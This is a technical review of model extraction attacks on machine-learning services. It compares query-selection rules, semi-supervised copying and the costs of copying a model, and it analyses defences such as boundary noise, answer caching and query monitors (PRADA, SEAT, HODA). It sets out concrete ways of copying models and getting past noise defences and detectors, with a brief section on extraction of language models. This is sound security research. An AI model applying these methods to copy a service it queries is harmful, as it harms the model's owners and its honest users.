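All but the first and last entries in the last column are interpolated from Gaikwad's figures. With five queries, uncertainty sampling does slightly worse than random, presumably because a substitute trained on so little data gives a poor estimate of where the boundary is. At 50 queries the two are almost level. After that, the reduction in queries grows from a factor of two to a factor of four. Active learning theory predicts this kind of growth when the target is in the attacker's hypothesis class.

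This growth is not visible in percentage points. The gain in agreement over random querying peaks at 4.2 points with 200 queries and shrinks to 0.5 points with 5,000, even though the copy trained on random queries then makes 25 times as many errors. When both copies are already very good, a small gain in points can mean needing far fewer queries to reach the same agreement.

### The saving in queries

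For deep networks, the saving is much smaller. Judging roughly from Pal and colleagues' results at neighbouring budgets, matching 20,000 k-center queries would take about 22,000 random queries for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 25,000 for IMDB, 28,000 for MR, 29,000 for GTSRB and 30,000 for AG News. Selection therefore saved between a tenth and a third of the queries, though this estimate is subject to the same noise as the agreement figures.

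| Study | Queries | Rule | Gain over random (points) | Runs per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | 10,000–30,000 | Entropy | −3.8 to 7.1, average 1.1 | No repeats reported |
| Pal and colleagues | 10,000–30,000 | k-center | −0.8 to 6.0, average 2.0 | No repeats reported |
| Pal and colleagues | 10,000–30,000 | DFAL, then k-center | −2.2 to 4.8, average 1.8 | No repeats reported |
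| Jindal and colleagues | 30,000 | Entropy | −4.9 to −1.6 | No repeats reported |
| Jindal and colleagues | 30,000 | k-center | −1.2 to 0.8 | No repeats reported |
| Jindal and colleagues | 30,000 | Ensemble (five models against one) | 3.8 to 7.1 | No repeats reported |
| Karmakar and Basu | 959–8,429 | Marich | At least 3.1 to 21.4, in accuracy | 10 |
| Gaikwad | 5–5,000 | Uncertainty | −2.7 to 4.2 | 20 |

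No selection rule wins in every setting. On deep networks, k-center is the safer choice because it rarely does much worse than random querying, while entropy sampling can do several points worse. On Gaikwad's linear target, uncertainty sampling was clearly worth using from a few hundred queries upwards. The two studies with the largest query budgets found the smallest gains and did not repeat their runs, so their evidence is the weakest.

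At these budgets, the choice of rule hardly matters to an attacker who cares only about money. The largest estimated saving from k-center, 10,000 queries, would have been worth one dollar at Amazon's old price.

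## Why are the measured savings smaller than the theory suggests?

For thresholds and halfspaces, choosing queries well reduces the number needed from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε). For deep networks, Pal and colleagues saved between a tenth and a third of the queries by using k-center selection. Researchers have offered several explanations for such modest savings, and published results allow a rough test of each.

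### The data the attacker starts with

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Avital Shafran and colleagues argue that an attack's success depends mainly on access to the kind of data the target learned from, and much less on how the attacker picks queries. They gave an attacker a random share of the target's training data and nothing else. On CIFAR-10, where the target was 95.54% accurate, the copy reached 79.21% with a tenth of the data and 92.09% with half. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the target was 83.64% accurate, and the copy reached 77.85% with a tenth of the data and 81.94% with half.

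The attacker could then add unrelated inputs, such as random noise or photographs from other data sets, until it had sent as many queries as the training set has items. These extra queries improved the CIFAR-10 copy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of them.

To find out why unrelated queries help, Shafran and colleagues built an altered target that returns the original model's answer when that model is confident about an input, and plausible but false probabilities otherwise. Similar inputs usually get the same false class, so the attacker can't detect the false answers by looking for inconsistencies. With this target, unrelated queries helped much less, and some copies were worse than those made without them. On MNLI, encyclopedia sentences and even real words in random order still helped somewhat, because they share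 many words with the real inputs.

With the confidence cut-off at 90%, the altered target also gave false answers to 16% of genuine CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy fell to 84%. These false answers may account for some of the harm to the copies. Even so, the experiment supports the idea that unrelated queries help only if the target answers them much as it answers ordinary inputs.

The attackers in these experiments chose queries at random, with DFME's generator, or with a reconstruction of Orekondy and colleagues' learned policy. None used uncertainty sampling or k-center. The results therefore show that the source of the inputs matters a great deal, but they don't measure how much an attacker gains by selecting well from a given source.

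Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) give figures for that comparison in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They copied CIFAR-10 classifiers from labels alone, using the target's own training images, similar photographs from the CINIC-10 collection, or pictures from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They produced optimized queries by running DFAL and then k-center, by altering images to lie near the copy's boundary, or by doing both. The table shows percent agreement for one target.

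| Source of images | 10,000 random queries | 10,000 optimized queries | 20,000 random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's training images | 91.0 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| CINIC-10 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Stable Diffusion | 73.4 | 78.6 | 76.2 |

With random queries, using the target's own images instead of the generated ones raises agreement by 17.6 points. Optimizing the queries adds at most 5.2 points, so Shafran and colleagues are right that the data matter more.

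Selection adds only 0.9 points on the target's own images, so a mismatch between the pool and the target's data doesn't explain why it saves so little. If mismatch were the cause, selection should work best on those images. By interpolation between the random results, 10,000 optimized queries do about as well as 16,000 random ones, a useful saving but far from an exponential one.

### What a label from the target is worth

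Shafran and colleagues also trained copies on the target's probabilities, on its labels alone, and on the true labels of the same images. The three kinds of copy did about equally well and improved equally fast, except that probabilities helped attackers with very little data. The researchers conclude that the target mostly just provides labels for the attacker's images.

Their set-up makes this result likely, because the target had been trained on the same images and presumably returned the true label for nearly all of them. Correia-Silva and colleagues used other images and found that the target's labels produced better copies than the true labels did, by almost eight points on one task.

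If the target is a labelling service, an attacker should compare its price with that of other labelling services. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon. Copying a model with DFME's 20 million queries is therefore worthwhile only if each query costs less than

$2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012.

Amazon used to charge $0.0001 per prediction, just below this limit. With Google's labelling price, the limit would be exactly $0.0001. An attacker who queries only 3,000 real images breaks even at $0.80 per query.

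The calculation wrongly treats these copies as equally good substitutes for the original. The 3,000 images are 5% of the data set, and even 10% of the training images gave a copy 16 points less accurate than the target. The calculation also leaves out the cost of training and assumes that collecting images is free. The calculation is least favourable to attacks that need millions of queries, and for the 10,000-query attacks in the table above, the limit would be $0.24 per query. As Shafran and colleagues acknowledge, labels for medical data cost much more, which would raise all these limits.

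### Learning from unlabelled inputs

An attacker can save far more queries by changing how the copy trains. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) copied image classifiers using semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones. With 250 queries, their copies were 95.8% accurate on SVHN and 88.0% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training was less accurate on both datasets even with 4,000 queries, so the method reduced the number of queries at least 16-fold.

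They used a training method that *MixMatch* (2019) had introduced. *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023) describes how it works in an extraction attack:

1. Make several versions of each unlabelled image, for example by shifting or cropping it, and let the copy predict a label for each version.
2. Combine these predictions into one guessed label, and make it more decisive. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for instance, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.
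3. Blend pairs of images, along with their labels or guessed labels, and train the copy on the blends.

With semi-supervised training, one queried photograph of a lorry can help to label many similar photographs. K-center is meant to save the same queries by skipping images close to ones it has already queried, so choosing queries carefully helps less once the training method uses the skipped images. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) cites two studies from 2021 that found only marginal benefits from combining active learning with semi-supervised training.

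The bounds on label complexity don't include the saving from semi-supervised training. They hold for every distribution and every target in the class, including targets that give similar images unrelated labels. Semi-supervised training works because real classifiers usually give similar images related labels. It also requires a large supply of suitable unlabelled images. In Jagielski and colleagues' attack, the queried images came from the target's training set, so the figure of 250 queries applies to an attacker who already has suitable images.

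A pretrained network gives the attacker a similar advantage. Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, used 10,000 randomly chosen queries to copy a classifier of 256 kinds of object. The target was 78.4% accurate. The copy was 78.1% accurate if it started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and 20.1% if it started from random weights. With pretraining, random querying therefore left almost no room for a selection rule to improve accuracy.

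### Queries sent in batches

In most of the theory, the attacker sees each answer before choosing the next query. Attackers on deep networks send hundreds or thousands of queries at a time, because retraining the copy after every answer would take too long.

Sending queries in batches increases the number needed to find the lender's cut-off. Finding it to within 1/1,024 of the range takes ten queries sent one at a time. If the attacker can send only two batches, the best plan is to space 31 queries evenly across the range, which leaves an interval 1/32 as wide, and then space 31 more evenly across that interval, for a total of 62. With a single batch, it takes 1,023 queries.

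Uncertainty sampling handles batches badly, because the inputs for which the copy's predictions are least certain are often close together, and their labels provide much the same information. Some newer rules therefore choose queries that are both uncertain and varied. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019) reports tests of such a rule with batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, starting from 100 randomly chosen labelled inputs.

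In Pal and colleagues' experiments, though, doubling the number of rounds barely helped, so batch size doesn't seem to be the main problem. Their smaller batches still held hundreds of queries, so much smaller ones could have a larger effect.

### Poor early copies

Selection rules rely on the current copy, which is poor at the start of an attack. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest this is why selection gave mixed results with few queries. They tried DFAL followed by k-center on generated images against three targets. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, the change in agreement ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 3.1. With 10,000 or 20,000, selection improved agreement in every test, by 1.2 to 5.2 points.

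Hacohen and colleagues tested whether better estimates of uncertainty would solve the problem. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and used it to judge which images were hard to classify. A second network started with 10 labelled images and, in each round, received the 10 more that the first network was most uncertain about. This worked even worse than the usual rules, whose estimates of uncertainty are unreliable. They suggest that the usual rules do better here because their errors make their choices more random. Poor early copies therefore can't be the whole explanation, because uncertain images are a bad choice at this stage even when the attacker can identify them correctly.

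### Mistakes that are hard to copy

Most of the bounds with exponential savings also assume that the attacker knows a hypothesis class containing the target. A wrong guess can greatly reduce accuracy when the copy starts from random weights. When Zhang and colleagues queried a small clothing classifier with white noise, a copy with the same architecture reached 62.6% accuracy, while a simpler network reached 23.6% and a larger one 25.1%.

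A target may be difficult to match exactly even when the attacker knows its architecture. Oliynyk and colleagues copied a ResNet-34 with another ResNet-34, using 45,000 of the target's own training images. Out of every 1,000 test images, the target got about 936 right, and the copy gave a different answer on only 15 of these. The copy also gave a different answer on 50 of the 64 images the target got wrong, so about three quarters of all disagreements were on images the target misclassified.

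Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits how closely a copy can agree with it. The limit isn't strict, since one of their copies agreed with a 91.76% accurate target on 91.95% of test images, but it helps explain why selection saves so little. If a target's mistakes follow no pattern that the copy can learn from a reasonable number of examples, they act much like noise, even though the target always gives the same answer to the same image. The agnostic bounds are then a better guide than the realizable ones, and they don't give an exponential saving when the attacker wants a copy very close to the best possible one. Uncertainty sampling may even make things worse by choosing more ambiguous images, where such mistakes are common.

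### Random selection as a strong baseline

Choosing which examples to label can also bring only small gains outside model extraction. Shafran and colleagues report that advanced active learning methods improve results on CIFAR-10 by up to 7% when 5% of the images have labels, and by up to 5% when 10% do.

Some of the published gains may also depend on experimental details. Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, found that recent methods beat random selection only under particular combinations of conditions. When they tuned the network properly and used newer techniques to prevent overfitting, all methods, including random selection, improved considerably, and the differences between them became negligible. This strengthens the suspicion that badly trained baselines account for part of Karmakar and Basu's large lead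 on CIFAR-10.

*Active Learning at the ImageNet Scale* (2021) calls random sampling "an incredibly robust baseline" and reports that popular selection rules can't compete with it in every setting. The paper reports that its own rule, BASE, can, so it doesn't rule out useful selection on large data sets.

Comparing extraction attacks is harder still, because they differ in what the attacker knows, what the service returns and how researchers measure success. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks on image classifiers, found that only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared with one another.

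### Typical inputs first, uncertain ones later

Hacohen and colleagues argue that a learner should choose typical inputs when it has few labels and unusual ones when it has many. This would explain why the same selection rule can help in one experiment and hurt in another.

In their example, 80% of inputs are easy and 20% are hard, and labels reduce the error on hard inputs at only a tenth of the rate. After m₁ labels for easy inputs and m₂ for hard ones, the error is

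0.8 e^(−m₁) + 0.2 e^(−0.1 m₂).

Easy labels reduce the error at a rate of 0.8 e^(−m₁) per label, and hard labels at a rate of 0.02 e^(−0.1 m₂). Suppose the labels so far were chosen at random, so 80% of them are for easy inputs. After two labels, the rates are 0.16 and 0.02, so the learner should favour easy inputs. After ten, they are 0.0003 and 0.016, so it should favour hard ones. The rates are equal at about 4.7 labels. This example is too simple to give a realistic switching point for a neural network. However, Hacohen and colleagues prove that a pair of linear classifiers also switches preference under certain conditions, and they observed similar behaviour in deep networks.

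TypiClust, a rule for small budgets, doesn't need an early copy. It first trains a network on the unlabelled images to measure how similar they are. It then sorts the images into clusters and queries the most typical image in each of the largest clusters that contain no labelled image. An image is more typical the closer its 20 nearest neighbours are to it.

In tests with roughly one to ten new labels per class in each round, TypiClust clearly beat random selection, while uncertainty sampling, core-set selection and the other usual rules did the same as random selection or worse. With semi-supervised training and only ten CIFAR-10 labels in total, TypiClust produced a classifier that was 93.2% accurate, which Hacohen and colleagues report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection. The small benefits in earlier studies may therefore reflect a poor choice of rule for a small budget. With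 large budgets, TypiClust does worse than other methods.

This theory fits several results from model extraction. On Gaikwad's linear target, uncertainty sampling did worse than random with 5 queries and much better with 200. In Oliynyk and colleagues' attacks, selection became reliable only at 10,000 queries. Jindal and colleagues' results for entropy sampling also fit the theory. They sent 30,000 queries to each target, but the targets had different numbers of classes.

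| Target | Queries per class | Entropy compared with random (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | −1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 300 | −2.0 |
| CUBS-200 | 150 | −4.8 |
| Caltech-256 | 117 | −4.9 |

The fewer queries there were per class, the more entropy sampling lost. This is weak evidence for a trend, because there were only four targets and they also differed in other ways. The theory also doesn't explain why entropy sampling still lost with 3,000 queries per class.

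Whether a budget counts as small depends on the task, so an attacker can't easily tell in advance. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes SelectAL, which compares a small-budget rule and a large-budget rule with random selection at the current budget, then chooses which kind of rule to use. Replacing both rules with others of the same kind didn't change its choices.

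### The case for larger savings

Oliynyk and colleagues think that earlier studies underestimated attackers. They recommend that attackers choose a network suited to the amount and complexity of their data, start from a pretrained network if the target did and from scratch otherwise, and use images at least as complex as the target's own. They also recommend that attackers without real images select their queries. Using 10,000 selected queries, their copies trained on generated images agreed with the target 75% to 79% of the time, whereas earlier attacks without real images typically used millions of queries.

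In these attacks, selection saved far more than the usual third. Against the target in the first table, 10,000 selected images gave 78.6% agreement, while querying all 45,000 generated images in the pool gave only 77.3%. The theory of realizable learning can't explain this, because extra correct answers never enlarge the version space. The quality of the images is a more likely cause. The copy trained on 10,000 random images agreed with the target on 92% of other generated images but on only 73% of real photographs. Many of the generated images were probably too easy to teach the copy much, and selection avoided some of them.

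Noise may account for part of the gain. Against another of the three targets, the agreement of a copy trained on random queries fell from 72.1% at 5,000 queries to 69.2% at 20,000, which makes selection look better at the larger budget. Oliynyk and colleagues' attacker also starts with an image generator and a copy network already trained on large collections of real images. Shafran and colleagues had argued that an attacker needs either suitable data or very many queries. A public image generator can apparently replace some of that data, but an attacker who tests the copy only on generated pictures would greatly overestimate its agreement with the target.

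## What do wrong or noisy answers do to the query count?

Most of the query counts so far assume that the target never gives a wrong answer. A service might give one by accident, for example while it switches between two versions of a model, or its owner might change some answers on purpose to make copying harder.

As with human labellers, a single wrong answer makes bisection search the wrong half from then on. If the lender's cut-off is 0.7 and the service wrongly answers 1 to the first query, at 0.5, the attacker ends up with a cut-off of 0.5. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) reports that the version-space method for halfspaces also fails with even small amounts of noise, because it shrinks the version space incorrectly and misses the true boundary.

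### Asking the same question many times

The obvious remedy is to send each query several times and take the most common answer. Proposition 1 of Chandrasekaran and colleagues gives the price. Suppose a query-synthesis learner needs q queries to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ when every answer is right. Suppose also that each answer is wrong with probability at most ρ, where ρ is below one half, and that errors on repeated queries are independent. An attacker can then reach error ε with probability 1 − 2δ using

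8/(1 − 2ρ)² × q ln(q/δ) queries.

In the proof, the attacker runs the learner, sends each of its queries r times and takes the majority answer. The chance that the majority is wrong on one query is at most e^(−r(1/2 − ρ)²/2), so the chance that any of the q majorities is wrong is at most q times that. Setting this bound equal to δ gives r = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ). The learner itself may fail with probability δ, which accounts for the 2δ.

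Copying the 64-feature halfspace to an error of 0.0001 took 900 queries without noise. With ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 8/0.04 = 200 and the logarithm is 9.8, so the attacker sends each query 200 × 9.8 = 1,960 times. The total is about 1.76 million queries, which cost $176 instead of 9 cents. With ρ = 0.1, the total is about 111,000. These counts are conservative, since Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, gives a quarter as many repeats.

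### Letting later answers correct earlier ones

Majority voting wastes queries by repeating each one until its answer is almost certain, even though later answers would expose many of the early mistakes. Chen and colleagues' method never rules out a candidate completely. On a line, it would give every possible cut-off a probability and always query the point with half the probability on each side. After each answer, it would multiply the probabilities on the side the answer favours by 2(1 − ρ) and the rest by 2ρ, which are 1.8 and 0.2 when ρ = 0.1.

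If the cut-off is again 0.7 but the first answer is wrong, the range below 0.5 gets 90% of the probability, and the attacker queries 0.28 next. Correct answers at 0.28, 0.40 and 0.47 then raise the probability that the cut-off is above 0.5 from 10% to 58%. The fifth query is at 0.57, so the attacker has recovered from the mistake without repeating a query.

For a halfspace, the method searches two features at a time. Suppose a target's three weights are in the ratio 3 : 4 : 12. The first search sets the third feature to zero and finds the ratio 3 : 4. The method then treats that mix of the first two features as a single feature with weight 5 (because 3² + 4² = 5²), and the second search finds the ratio 5 : 12. With d features, the method needs d − 1 searches and on the order of d(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) queries in total. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 1,000 features, the error was 10 to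 1,000 times smaller than with majority voting on the same number of queries, and the advantage was largest when noise was highest.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used this method on the 64-feature target with ρ = 0.4. It reached an error of 0.0001 after 36,546 queries, which cost $3.65. That is about 40 times as many queries as without noise, but a 48th of the 1.76 million in Proposition 1. The second comparison is a little unfair to voting, because it compares a measurement with a guarantee. With its constants filled in, Chen and colleagues' theorem guarantees success with roughly 70,000 queries, which is still a 25th of the guarantee for voting.

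A better algorithm couldn't save much more. By Shannon's formula for noisy channels, an answer that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.029 bits of information instead of one. The packing floor of 774 queries therefore rises to about 26,600. (Like the original floor, this is a calculation and not a published figure.)

A real attacker would also need to know ρ in advance. They couldn't decide when to stop by waiting for the copy to settle down, because it changes greatly from one step to the next, so they would probably have to use the theorem's query budget.

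The burden on the attacker is still small compared with the harm to honest customers, who would get a wrong answer 40% of the time. If the service flips only 10% of its answers, the minimum number of queries the attacker needs rises from 774 to about 1,460, which is less than double. *D-ADD* similarly concludes that defences that alter every answer offer minimal protection, especially when attackers use only labels, because the noise must stay limited. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested several label-only attacks against a 10% flip rate. Its own attack still made the best copies, but that ranking doesn't show how many extra queries the flips would require.

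### The same wrong answer every time

A service can make repeated queries useless by storing and reusing its answers, including the wrong ones. An attacker who sends the same input 1,960 times then gets 1,960 copies of one answer. The errors are no longer independent, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply.

However, an attacker can easily get around a service that stores its answers to exact inputs. For a halfspace through the origin, multiplying x by a positive number never changes the true label, so the attacker can send x, 2x, 3x and so on, and get an answer with fresh noise each time. For other targets, a tiny change to the input would usually work. To prevent this, the service has to give similar inputs the same wrong answer. Whole regions of inputs then get wrong answers, so the service is in effect running a different model, for honest customers too. If that model lies outside the attacker's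 hypothesis class, the problem becomes agnostic and the ν²/ε² term returns.

### Noise where the attacker is looking

An owner can do better by putting the errors near the boundary. In a defense that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed in 2014, the service learns a distribution of accurate linear classifiers and draws a new one to answer each query. The classifiers disagree mainly near the boundary, so answers are nearly random there and reliable farther away.

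Suppose the target has 64 features and a weight vector w of length 1, and for each query the service adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every weight. The table below shows the results for inputs of length 1. The last column uses the formula in Proposition 1, again with q = 900 and δ = 0.05.

| Distance from boundary | Wrong answers | Repeats for a reliable vote |
|---|---|---|
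| 0.1 | Practically none | 1 |
| 0.01 | 16% | About 170 |
| 0.001 | 46% | About 12,000 |
| 0.0001 | 49.6% | About 1.2 million |

An honest customer whose inputs are spread evenly in all directions gets a wrong answer only about 2.5% of the time, because such inputs lie 0.1 from the boundary on average. Flipping 2.5% of all answers at random would give customers just as many wrong answers, but would raise the minimum number of queries an attacker needs by only a fifth.

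Synthesized queries cluster near the boundary. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured the answers to them under this defence, the average error rate was close to one half, and neither majority voting nor Chen and colleagues' method recovered the target. They explain that the attacker can't tell which inputs have an error rate above one half, where a vote would settle on the wrong label. Some of the rates above one half may be due to sampling error, since they estimated each from 1,000 draws. If the noise is centred on the true w, as in the example above, no rate exceeds one half. Voting would then work in principle, but it would take many queries, as the last row of the table shows.

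A much cruder attack succeeded. The attacker queries random inputs of length 1 and writes each answer as +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by its answer, adds up the results, and takes the direction of the sum as its estimate of w. Suppose w = (1, 0), and the attacker queries (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The answers are +1 and −1, so the sum is (0.8, 0.6) − (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, −0.2), which is already within about 8 degrees of w.

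With many queries, the parts at right angles to w cancel out, while the parts along w add up as long as answers are right more often than wrong. An input near the boundary is almost at right angles to w, so a wrong answer there subtracts very little from the sum along w. The attacker can also tell from the length of the sum whether they have underestimated the noise.

This attack takes on the order of d/ε² queries, and more if the noise is large. In the experiments, an error of about 0.1 took at most 10,000 queries and an error of about 0.001 took about 10 million, or $1,000 at Amazon's old price. These figures are rough, since by the d/ε² rule the smaller error should take 10,000 times as many queries, not 1,000 times. Without the defence, an error of 0.001 on the 64-feature target took about 700 queries, or 7 cents. Some of the increase comes from the attack's use of averaging, which would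 need order d/ε² queries even if every answer were right. But against fresh noise of this kind, no method can bring the count back down to order log(1/ε), because each answer carries only limited information about the boundary's exact position.

Active learning saves queries by concentrating on inputs near the decision boundary, but the owner can also corrupt answers there with the least harm to honest customers. This defence can therefore remove most of the advantage of choosing queries, so the attacker needs roughly as many as in passive learning.

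That price may still be low, because the defence has little effect on honest users only if few of their inputs lie near the boundary, and then a copy doesn't need to be precise there. A geometric error of 0.1 means the copy is wrong on about 3% of evenly spread inputs, close to the 2.5% error rate of the noisy service in the example. Ten thousand queries cost a dollar. In *Learning with unreliable boundary queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995) showed that a learner whose typical examples don't come from the unreliable region can still learn a target as complicated as the intersection of two halfspaces.

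### Later boundary defences

The boundary differentially private layer (BDPL) randomly flips answers to queries within a fixed distance of the decision boundary and leaves all other answers unchanged. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) gives the flip probability in the original experiments as 0.48.

Because 0.48 is below one half, Proposition 1 covers this defence if the flips are independent. An attacker who needs 900 noise-free queries would repeat each one about 49,000 times. The number of repeats hardly changes as the copy becomes more precise, whereas against the randomized classifier it grows a hundredfold for each tenfold gain in precision. Active learning therefore keeps its exponential saving, although the query count is multiplied by a large constant.

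In practice, BDPL did fail against large numbers of queries. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) reports that the extraction rate in BDPL's own experiments could come close to 90%. According to the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a query-flooding attack later broke BDPL. Another survey, *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), says BDPL can't withstand this attack unless the service stores its answers.

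*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) combines boundary noise with stored answers. The target model predicts the costs of a user's options and returns only the best decision. Classification is a special case, with one decision for each class. Without a defence, attacks that sampled near the boundary made better copies than attacks that didn't adapt their queries. The defence randomizes a decision only when the predicted costs lie within a chosen distance of a boundary, and it returns the same decision if the query is repeated.

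They prove that the average loss to users grows at most in proportion to that distance, because two decisions are almost equally good near the boundary between them and picking the worse one adds little loss. They also prove a minimum error for the copy, but only for attackers who treat every altered answer as the target's true choice. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who expects noise and averages it out. It also doesn't establish how many extra queries an attacker would need.

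Measuring the loss this way suits a video recommender better than a lender. An applicant just above the cut-off has nearly the same score as one just below it, so a wrongful rejection counts as a tiny loss even though the applicant doesn't get the loan. *CITED* (2026), a paper on protecting graph neural networks, assumes that attackers query near the boundary while ordinary users mostly stay where the model is confident. But borderline applicants are ordinary users who fall near the boundary, and attackers using the averaging attack don't query there.

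Owners of language models can alter the text of their answers so that a copy learns less from it. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested three of these defences against three attacks, each allowed 1,000 queries. Without a defence, the copies were between 57.6% and 63.3% accurate. Across the nine combinations of defence and attack, the largest drop in accuracy was 3.5 percentage points. The other eight changes were about one point or less, and two of them were slight increases.

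## Are efficient queries easier to detect?

Altering answers affects honest customers as well as attackers. An owner can instead watch the queries and block customers who seem to be copying the model. This works only if attackers' queries look different from honest customers' queries.

Suppose 2% of a lender's ordinary applicants fall close to the cut-off, while half of an attacker's queries do. A monitor that raised an alarm when at least 5 of a customer's first 20 queries were close to the cut-off would catch this attacker 99% of the time and falsely flag about one ordinary customer in 26,000. An attacker who sent randomly chosen applications would look like an ordinary customer. Efficient queries are more conspicuous, but a monitor has fewer of them to check. An attacker using bisection needs only ten, and would finish before the monitor had received 20.

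### Distances between queries

The detector in *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) examines how a customer's queries relate to one another. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query that got the same label. For images, this distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. To save memory, the detector compares each new query with only some of the earlier ones. It needs about 30 megabytes for a customer who has sent 6,000 photographs of traffic signs.

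Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, and Juuti and colleagues expected the same of ordinary customers' queries. Once PRADA has about 100 distances, it discards those more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic from the rest:

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean, and the constants aᵢ reflect how sorted values from a normal distribution are usually spaced. W is close to 1 if the distances look normally distributed. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold that the owner sets.

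For example, W is 0.99 for the distances 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but 0.55 for 5, 5, 5, 5 and 9. A real test would need more than five distances.

Attackers who make queries by changing the pixel values of a few real images produce distances like the second set. If an attacker changes each of a digit image's 784 pixels by 0.1, the new image lies 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original, or less if some pixels reach black or white. Thousands of images made this way would therefore produce similar distances.

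Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two image classifiers. The table shows how many queries each attack had sent when PRADA raised the alarm.

| Target and threshold | False alarms | Line search | Shifted images | Shifts in varied directions | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | – |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
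| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% (without photo sequences) | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

PRADA usually raised the alarm soon after the attacker began constructing queries. The attacks that alter images started with 100 real digits or 430 real traffic signs, which raised no alarm. Tramèr and colleagues' line-search attack started with 5,000 images of random noise, which also raised no alarm. PRADA detected that attack within 20 to 560 queries after it began searching for the boundary.

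If an alarm stops an attack early, the attacker gets very little. Papernot and colleagues' attack on the MetaMind digit classifier took 6,400 queries, and an alarm after 120 would have stopped it in the first round.

### False alarms

To measure false alarms, Juuti and colleagues simulated customers who each sent 6,000 images picked at random from one data set. But a real customer, such as a self-driving car approaching a road sign, may send 30 very similar photographs of the sign. When Juuti and colleagues simulated this, the distances were further from a normal distribution. The threshold of 0.94, the only one in the table that caught every attack on the traffic-sign model, then produced many false alarms. They concede that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

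The percentages in the table refer to blocks of 50 queries, not to customers. A customer who sends 6,000 queries goes through 120 blocks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per block, 51% of such customers would set off at least one alarm if the alarms were independent. They probably aren't, because PRADA tests each customer's accumulated history. In that case fewer customers would set off alarms, but each of them would set off several.

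### Natural images and later detectors

PRADA has little to detect when an attacker queries natural photographs, because each photograph was taken separately and the distances between them vary as they do among an ordinary customer's queries. Selection rules such as k-center have little effect on this variation, because they choose among photographs without altering them. Pal and colleagues reported that PRADA failed to detect their ActiveThief attack.

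Borrowed photographs can still look odd because of their subjects, such as pictures of dogs sent to a traffic-sign classifier. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021), Pal and several of the same colleagues introduced VarDetect, which compares the distribution of a customer's queries with that of ordinary inputs. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to summarize inputs in a few numbers. They reported that VarDetect separated three types of attack queries from ordinary ones and raised an alarm for each type.

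*HODA* (2022) detects attackers by how difficult their queries are for the model. The harder an image is, the later in training the model's label for it settles. HODA makes a histogram of when the labels for a customer's queries settled and compares it with the histogram for ordinary customers. It reported a high detection rate from only 100 queries per customer. An attacker without suitable data tends to send images that are unusually hard or easy for the model, so this method can work on natural images too.

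*SEAT* (2021) looks for pairs of similar queries and cancels accounts that send too many such pairs. It judges similarity with a network trained to recognize altered versions of the same image. The paper reports that this made extraction 3.8 to 16 times as expensive, even when attackers adapted to it. If the whole increase were in query fees, an extraction that cost 64 cents, the price of 6,400 queries at Amazon's old rate, would cost about ten dollars at the high end of that range.

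The next table shows the number of queries alongside what a monitor might notice. The entries about PRADA come from tests of a detector, while the others are inferred from how the attackers obtain their inputs.

| Query source | Queries in earlier examples | What a monitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection for a cut-off | 10 | Queries crowding towards one point, but very few of them |
| Invented queries, 64-feature halfspace | About 900 | Made-up inputs close to the boundary |
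| Shifted images, digits | 3,200 to 51,200 | Repeated distances; PRADA raised an alarm after 120 |
| Borrowed photographs, selected or random | 10,000 to 30,000 | Ordinary distances, perhaps the wrong subjects; PRADA missed ActiveThief |
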